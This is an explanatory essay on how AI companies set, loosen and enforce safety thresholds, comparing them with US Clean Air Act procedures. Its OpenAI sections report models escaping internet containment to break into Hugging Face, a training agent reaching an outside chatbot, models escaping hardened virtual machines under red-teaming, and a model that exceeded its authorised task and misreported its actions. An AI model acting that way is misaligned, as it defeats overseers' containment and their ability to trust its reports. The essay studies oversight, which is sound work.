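Anthropic first loosened its policy after reviewing its own record. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, so they may have understated the model's abilities. The policy had also promised tests with enough margin to give warning before a model trained with six times as much computation could reach a threshold. One set of tests was not designed to provide that margin, and Anthropic admitted that it had no technique for making such predictions confidently.

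Anthropic doubled the permitted gap between tests, from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Better tests may be worth waiting for, but models improve in the meantime. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, the best models gain about 3.5 points on its capability index in three months and 7 points in six.

Even a clarification can move a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI abilities would improve twice as fast, or only that researchers would become twice as productive. In April Anthropic said it meant the improvement in abilities. If progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, because chips are scarce, then doubling the rate of progress would take a fourfold rise in productivity. A model would therefore reach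 the threshold later under Anthropic's reading than under the other, which requires productivity only to double.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on theft by insiders. Anthropic's security standard originally made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and called the revision minor. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added protection against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The paper welcomes the change but finds the new governance section thin.

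Google DeepMind has mostly widened its policy. The policy first covered autonomy, biological threats, hacking and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024), and the company later added procedures for deceptive models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version as covering more risks and assessing them more carefully. The company says its thresholds come from "ongoing analysis", but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no explanation of that analysis in the policy. The institute made the same criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had admitted to being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

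### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's original policy tied each listed ability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In May 2025 the company activated the third level, ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that any had.

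Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

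Anthropic risked a false alarm by acting as if a model had crossed the threshold. It could tolerate that risk because it could build the safeguards, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and keep selling its models.

In February 2026 Anthropic faced similar doubt about a different threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The decision now depended heavily on the company's opinion of its own model. It probably made little practical difference, because reaching the threshold would have required an analysis similar to one Anthropic published anyway, a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable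 than Claude Opus 4.5.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its safety roadmap contains public goals instead of "hard commitments", and the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

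According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Anthropic's case for changing its policy is stronger than an appeal to competition alone. The higher safety levels might require safeguards that no company can build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". With inconclusive tests and unattainable safeguards, the old policy could have stopped Anthropic indefinitely, on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to stop. The company had left the higher levels largely undefined, so it could have avoided this by setting easy requirements for them. It said that would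 undermine the spirit of the policy, and withdrawing the commitment openly was certainly more honest.

How much one company's pause would achieve depends on the danger. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% risk a year of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one company stops. But if the danger is a criminal who will use whichever model is available, and all five models are equally good, one company's withdrawal changes almost nothing. It could make things worse if customers move to a less careful developer. Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing for misuse than for accidents in its own laboratories, but the company dropped the commitment for both.

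The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the withdrawn pause, and that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

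In July, five months after the change, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the companies assessed, partly for its relatively well-established safety framework. The signatures therefore do not show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. But the critics are right about the promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard. Anthropic withdrew the promise before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not break the rule as written, but it removed the rule when keeping it looked likely to become hard.

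Early thresholds were bound to be guesses, which is a good reason to revise descriptions of dangerous abilities but a weaker reason to change what happens when a company cannot make those abilities safe. Poor tests alone do not justify that change, since Anthropic responded to them in May 2025 by adding safeguards. Anthropic now promises less, but its new risk reports partly make up for this. They must describe any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, so outsiders may learn more about the risks than before.

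### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

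This is the marginal-risk argument again, but the clause could permit much weaker safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival's stop 80%. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 90%, its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's, but ten times as many attacks would get through. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether this meaningfully increased the overall risk. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

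OpenAI also reconsidered when to test its models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2023 version, says the company planned to run tests at least every time the effective computation used in training doubled. By 2025 OpenAI could sometimes improve models without a major new training run, so a trigger based on computation might have missed advances. OpenAI therefore added automated tests that it could run more often.

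### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI's 2026 overhaul followed an accident in July. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a policy focused on safeguards before release was poorly suited to this danger.

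OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

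In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

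In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These rules cover training much better than the old ones did. A safety case can also combine evidence that no single test captures, and reviewers can challenge its assumptions. But someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. A company under pressure to release a model could accept a weak argument more easily than it could explain away a failed test that had a published pass mark.

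### When the limits stopped work

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case of a written threshold causing a delay. OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

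Further tests confirmed the suspicion. In one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

The threshold made OpenAI act before it was certain, but it did not determine when the model was safe enough to release. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success against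 Astra and a more than 99% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so the real chance should be lower, but the framework does not specify an acceptable level.

OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. It gave both the Hugging Face accident and the warning about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the written threshold was not the only cause.

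The September pause had a different cause. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured internet address service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI's August rule allowed only 30 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

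The August rule can explain why staff stopped the agent's job, but it did not require halting work on all the most capable models. OpenAI seems to have decided on that wider halt in response to the incident. This was probably a good decision, because the same weakness could have affected other jobs. OpenAI added two independent layers to block internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

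On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its actions properly.

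This decision combined a written procedure with judgement. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026) had described in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside OpenAI. But OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 compared the model with its predecessor, not with a published pass mark. A rule that no new model may behave worse than the last would at least stop standards from slipping with each release, but it would depend heavily on how well the last model behaved.

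The shelved model is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned product for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that outsiders can predict when it will.

### Who writes, tests and judges

Each company writes its own thresholds and runs most of the tests for whether a model has reached them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can in effect halt the release of models. It regards the July accident as the biggest test yet of that arrangement.

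Outsiders have some influence. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published their own report on the Hugging Face accident. Anthropic's policy requires external review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, though the company said in February 2026 that the requirement did not yet apply to its models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

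The law covers only part of what the companies promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets Californian and European requirements, and said that some of its other safety practices go beyond the law. California cannot fine a company for breaking a commitment that the company has already removed from its framework.

Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing severe risks. He called for mandatory national standards, independent assessment and shared rules on when development should slow or stop. These measures would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because its competitors would have to slow or stop too.

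The White House has so far chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors, and agree with them on the scope of the work, a month before the standards are settled.

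Companies control their own policies from the start, so capture is better judged by whether they also come to control the auditors and standards that are supposed to be independent. Hiring an auditor would not prove this, since companies in many industries pay for their own audits. It would be more worrying if a developer could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding, choose which models the auditor saw, or supply test results that nobody else could check. It would also be suspicious if minimum standards required no more than the least careful signatory already did, especially if company employees had drafted them.

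The timing of changes could provide further evidence. If companies repeatedly loosened thresholds shortly before their models would have crossed them, and tightened only those their models were far from reaching, chance or better science would be unlikely to explain the changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more insiders in the same month that it activated the standard. This is only one case, and Anthropic published the change, but an auditor should examine the timing.

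## Rules that guard a threshold against arbitrariness, drift and capture

When an AI company rewrites its own threshold, outsiders can do little except notice. Regulators of older hazards have tried various rules to make limits harder to bend. American air-quality standards are a good test of these rules because the Clean Air Act combines several of them and has decades of results. The rules have worked best when someone outside the agency could enforce them, and worst when they depended on the official they were supposed to restrain.

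### What does not carry over to AI

Toxicologists can increase the dose of a chemical they give rats tenfold and count the extra tumours. Climate scientists can estimate how much each billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet. Nobody has a similar way to estimate deaths from an AI model's test score, and there are hardly any past AI catastrophes to count.

AI risks also involve adversaries. Limiting benzene doesn't change how toxic it is, but a criminal whose request one model refuses can rephrase it or try another model. And models change within months, so a safety test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, whereas a 1980 study of benzene still describes the same chemical. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

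Thomä and Caldecott launched the concept of "Silicon Boundaries" at Oxford in March 2026 as an attempt to apply the planetary boundaries framework directly to AI and related technologies. They define a boundary as the point at which these technologies add more to social instability than they bring in benefits. As in the original framework, there are nine categories, here including social cohesion, financial stability and health. They contain more than thirty individual boundaries, none of which has a number yet. One diagram shows 1.5°C for global warming beside question marks for silicon, with screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as possible measures.

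Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the effect of computing depends on what people use it for and how society responds, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect whoever emits it. They cite evidence that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, but they do not estimate how much loneliness a given amount of computing causes, which a threshold would require. They argue correctly that unsettled science does not mean the boundaries don't exist, but this is not evidence that they do, and for now the framework is a research agenda.

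Procedures transfer better than numbers. A rule that a company may not choose its own auditor doesn't need a dose-response curve.

### A published derivation

A threshold's derivation is the series of steps that leads from the evidence to the threshold. If regulators publish it, critics can see which step to challenge and which new findings should change the threshold.

The two recent decisions on soot derived the limit differently. The 2020 decision kept it at 12 micrograms, relying on the average across American studies that used air monitors, which was 13.5. In 2024 the new Administrator instead took the lowest long-term average in any key American study, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it.

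These methods respond very differently to new research. Suppose ten studies average 13.5 and an eleventh reports 9.3. The average of all eleven is 13.1, so the new study changes little under the first method but determines the limit under the second.

The D.C. Circuit had already upheld several limits based on the lowest average, which made the 2024 decision easier to defend. But each Administrator chose a method when the studies were already available. A derivation protects better against arbitrariness when regulators commit to the method before they have the studies.

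For AI, the derivation of a threshold would have to state the harm, the assumed number of attackers and how much a model with a given score would help them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what it should be.

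### Separating the estimate from the choice

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, that agencies clearly distinguish risk assessment (estimating how much harm an exposure would cause) from risk management (deciding what to do about it, in light of costs, politics and values). The committee wanted to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a decision. It did not want a separate institution for each job, because assessors still had to answer regulators' questions.

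The EPA divides its work on air in a similar way. According to *Fifty years of EPA science for air quality management and control*, research staff summarise the science, and another office assesses what it means for policy.

The law also bars the EPA from considering costs in the decision, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. States can consider costs later, when they decide how to comply, and the EPA can relax enforcement case by case. In their petitions over the soot limit, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and 25 states ask the court whether the EPA must consider costs when it revises a limit early.

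The 2001 ruling described fine particles as harmful at any concentration above zero, so only a limit of zero would remove all the risk. The Administrator has to set the limit higher than that, but is banned from considering cost, the most obvious reason for doing so. An official who thinks a stricter limit would cost too much may therefore be tempted to call the evidence uncertain instead. Costs can also affect when a limit is tightened. In 2011 President Obama had the EPA withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy.

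Separating the two jobs makes it harder to adjust an estimate after seeing which answer would be convenient, even though the separation can't be complete. The usual objection is that assessors make value judgements too, as the pathologists did when they classified borderline tumours in rats. The 1983 committee acknowledged this by listing dozens of points at which an assessor must choose between plausible assumptions, and it asked agencies to publish guidelines for those choices.

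For AI, someone other than the testers would first set the tolerable level of risk. The testers would then estimate the risk as a range and list their assumptions. Company leaders now often do both jobs, knowing what a delay would cost. Legislators should weigh costs and benefits openly when they choose the tolerable level, but those considerations should not influence the risk estimate.

### Reviews that happen on time

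*NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the Clean Air Act's five-yearly reviews that were overdue in April 2026. Each due date below is five years after the last review.

| Pollutant | Year of current limit | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
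| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |

*The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a critical study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Act and found that the EPA had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

A review deadline that relies on lawsuits works only if the people who can sue want the review. *EPA Proposes Tighter Particulate Air Pollution Standards* (Weinhold, 2012) reports that the EPA proposed a stricter soot limit in 2012 after a court ordered it to act on an overdue review. That December, the agency cut the limit from 15 to 12. But Jenner & Block found no pending suit over any of the five overdue reviews, because environmental groups now fear that they would dislike the results.

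Those groups did sue over the EPA's failure to name the areas that exceed the new soot limit. Jones (2026), in *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*, reports that on 17 July a federal judge gave the agency until 6 February 2027 to name them, a year after its original deadline. The order limits the delay, but polluters in those areas may still gain a year.

Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI. Reviews could instead follow events such as a serious accident or a model reaching a warning level, with a yearly review even if no such event occurs. The climate review of 2013–2015 worked partly because governments had agreed in advance on its date and the question it would answer.

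Late reviews should also have a consequence. When a review of an air pollution limit is late, the old limit stays in force, which benefits anyone who prefers it. An AI rule could end a company's permission to run a model above the warning level if the company delayed the review. The reviewer would need a deadline too, because otherwise it could block a product by doing nothing.

### Who sits on the committee

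The EPA Administrator appoints the seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the Administrator (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Administrator must explain any departure from the committee's advice, and this duty has had legal consequences. In 2006 the EPA kept the annual soot limit at 15 micrograms per cubic meter against the committee's advice, and in 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained its decision.

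*EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, goes so far as to call agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving in court. That influence makes control of the committee's membership valuable.

In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of particle specialists that had supported the committee. The dismissed Particulate Matter Review Panel (2018) protested the decision, noting that the agency had supplemented the committee's seven members with outside experts for four decades. The panel kept meeting without the EPA, and by October 2019 it was leaning towards a limit of 8 to 10 (Reilly, 2019, *Indy Science Panel Touts Tougher Soot Standards, Hopes Courts Will Help*). The official committee, working without the panel, split over whether to keep the limit at 12.

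In 2021 a new Administrator dismissed the entire committee and reappointed only two of its members, as The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported. A majority of the new committee recommended 8 to 10, the same range as the disbanded panel. The two recommendations were not fully independent, because the new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had belonged to that panel. It is more persuasive that one of the two returning members, who had supported 12 in 2020, later found it inadequate in light of newer evidence.

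The Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025, and the EPA did not name replacements until March 2026. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists a consultant as chair and six other members, including two state officials and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and the carbon black producer Orion Engineered Carbons. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of them is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats.

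The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* praised the chair and another member, both of whom have links to the association. It also complained that the Biden administration had fired one of them from a different EPA board in 2021. But two of the seven people assessing the health evidence now work for companies that a stricter limit could affect, though industry employees may well know more than academics about how factories control emissions. The chair was appointed by an Administrator who asked a court to strike the limit down.

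Conflict-of-interest rules can also remove the wrong people. In 2007 the toxicologist Deborah Rice chaired an EPA panel that reviewed a flame retardant. An industry group, the American Chemistry Council, accused her of bias, partly because she had told Maine's legislature that the chemical was dangerous. The EPA dismissed her and deleted her comments from the report, according to *The Case of Deborah Rice*. Rice had expressed an expert opinion, which is different from having a financial stake in the outcome.

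An AI panel should therefore bar anyone with a financial stake in a developer from drafting or voting, but let them give evidence. The same rule would have stopped chemical companies' employees from drafting the workplace limits for their own products. It would be demanding for AI, because many of the people who know the models best hold shares in the companies that build them.

Appointments matter as much as conflicts of interest. If the panel had nine seats, six-year terms and three vacancies every two years, a new government could replace only a third of the members in its first two years. Several bodies should share the appointments, and nobody should be able to dismiss a member without showing misconduct.

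### A warning level below the limit

A warning level gives people time to act before the limit is reached. OSHA's benzene rule sets one at 0.5 parts per million, half the legal limit. At that level, employers must begin regular measurements and offer medical checks to workers who are often exposed.

For AI, the gap has to allow for how fast models improve while a company prepares its safeguards. If a model's success rate on some dangerous task doubles at regular intervals,

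warning level = limit ÷ 2^(time needed to respond ÷ doubling time)

With a limit of 5%, a doubling time of three months and four months to prepare, the warning level is about 2%. If preparation takes six months, it is 1.25%.

The formula assumes steady progress, but a new model can jump past both levels at once. Developers would therefore have to test a model during training as well as after it. The doubling time is also a forecast, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently make a similar forecast.

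### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

The same people usually want a limit loosened, because they bear the cost of meeting it, while the people it protects are scattered and may not know about it. Requiring more proof before loosening a limit can offset this imbalance.

American air law does this only in part. If the EPA relaxes a health limit, areas that had not met the old limit must keep controls at least as strict as before. But the EPA follows the same procedure whether it tightens or relaxes a limit. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the soot limit, it ruled that the EPA may revise a limit between the five-yearly reviews without another thorough review. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that the current EPA can use this quicker route too. It would still have to propose a change, invite comments and justify the new number with evidence. Vargas explains that the EPA had tried to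 avoid this work by asking the court to strike down the limit.

Such a rule could entrench a bad number, as the 1992 court ruling did with American workplace limits. Companies would also set a lax threshold initially if they knew they could never loosen it. The rule should therefore require better evidence for loosening a threshold without forbidding it.

Someone also has to recognise when a threshold has been loosened, which can be hard because AI companies often change a definition or a test without changing the headline threshold. One check would be to apply the old and new versions to models that testers have already assessed. If the old version would have stopped a model and the new one would let it through, the change is a loosening, whatever the company calls it. The stricter procedure for loosening a threshold should also limit the change to future models, so that a company can't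 move a threshold just as a model reaches it.

### Testing by outsiders

State and local agencies run most of the monitors that show whether a town's air meets the soot limit, so local factories don't decide this themselves. The agencies use methods that the EPA approves, and anyone can look up the results. When the EPA lowered the limit to 12 micrograms per cubic meter, earlier readings showed that more than 44 million people lived in counties that would exceed it, according to Weinhold (2013), in *New Primary Standard Set for Fine Particulate Matter*.

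Even when measurements are independent, officials can delay acting on them, as the EPA did with the new soot limit. An AI rule should therefore make the consequence follow directly from the test result, without a further announcement.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. But fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and the survey never asked directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them thoroughly. The companies being tested should pay for this through a common fund that they don't control.

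### One AI threshold written out in full

The following example combines these rules. It concerns hacking, where testers can easily make hundreds of attempts. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage |
| Tolerance | AI models may together add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. The legislature chooses this figure. |
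| Assumptions | 200 attempts a year by people who need a model's help; safeguards stop 95% of them; 1 in 1,000 successful break-ins becomes a catastrophe |
| Measured quantity | Share of 300 secret, well-defended test networks that the model breaks into without human help, trying each once with its safeguards off |
| Limit | 5%. A model passes only if testers can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is lower, which allows at most 8 successes. |
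| Warning level | 2%, judged in the same way, so 2 successes set it off. The developer must then prepare stronger safeguards and test monthly. |
| Consequence | No release, and no staff use outside an isolated laboratory, until outside testers confirm that stronger safeguards bring the calculated risk back down |
| Tester | An accredited laboratory that the panel assigns and the common fund pays |
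| Reviewer | A nine-member panel with staggered terms and no financial stake in any developer |
| Review | Yearly, and within 30 days of a serious accident, a rival's release at or above the limit, or a model that passes 80% of the test |
| Tightening | A simple majority of the panel. It takes effect at once but lapses after six months unless the panel confirms it with published reasons. |
| Loosening | New evidence, two-thirds of the panel and 60 days of public comment. It applies only to models that testers have not yet assessed. |

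The limit follows from the assumptions. Of the 200 attempts, 10 get past the safeguards. If the model succeeds in 10% of those, there is one break-in a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which is exactly the tolerance. Setting the limit at half that success rate, 5%, leaves a margin. If a model succeeded half the time, safeguards would need to stop 99.5% of attempts to keep the risk the same as at the 5% limit.

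Writing this down exposes a weak point. If every attacker refused by one model then tried two others with equally good but independent safeguards, about 14% would get help instead of 5%. Keeping the total at 5% would require a limit below 2%. A critic could make that argument to the panel, and the company could not dismiss it as opinion.

Suppose a foreign company releases a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. All 200 attackers can now use it, which raises the yearly risk to 1 in 100, ten times the tolerance. A domestic competitor whose own model is over the limit says holding it back no longer protects anybody.

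The developer may be largely right, but the limit stays the same. The panel has 30 days to decide whether to grant an exception for that one model, and must publish the total risk along with its reasons. Any exception expires after six months, so that the rival's conduct does not become the new standard. The threshold is weakest in this case because no domestic rule can stop the foreign company. A domestic rule can only prevent one reckless release from permanently loosening the limit for everyone else.

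Suppose a model saturates a test by breaking into 290 of its 300 networks. The developer says the test is out of date because real networks now have better defences. The result stands while the panel commissions a harder test, and the laboratory runs earlier models on both versions. If a model that failed the old test by breaking into 30 networks breaks into only 4 on the new one, keeping the old pass mark would loosen the threshold. To justify keeping it, the panel would need evidence that real defences had improved as much as those in the test.

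Suppose the laboratory counts 11 successes, but the developer disputes 3 of them, saying they came from networks the laboratory had set up wrongly. With 8 successes the model would pass. The panel treats the limit as crossed for now and assigns a second laboratory, which tries 300 new networks and counts 6 successes. The combined total is 17 out of 600, which puts the upper bound at about 4.2%. Leaving out the 3 disputed cases lowers it to about 3.6%. The model passes either way, so nobody has to decide whether those cases count.

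The panel allows only one retest and counts both rounds. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 3% chance of passing a single round by luck. If its developer could repeat the test ten times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to 29%. The drawback of this strictness is that a model with a true rate of only 3% would fail its first round more than half the time. A developer confident in its model could reduce that risk by paying for more test networks before the first round.
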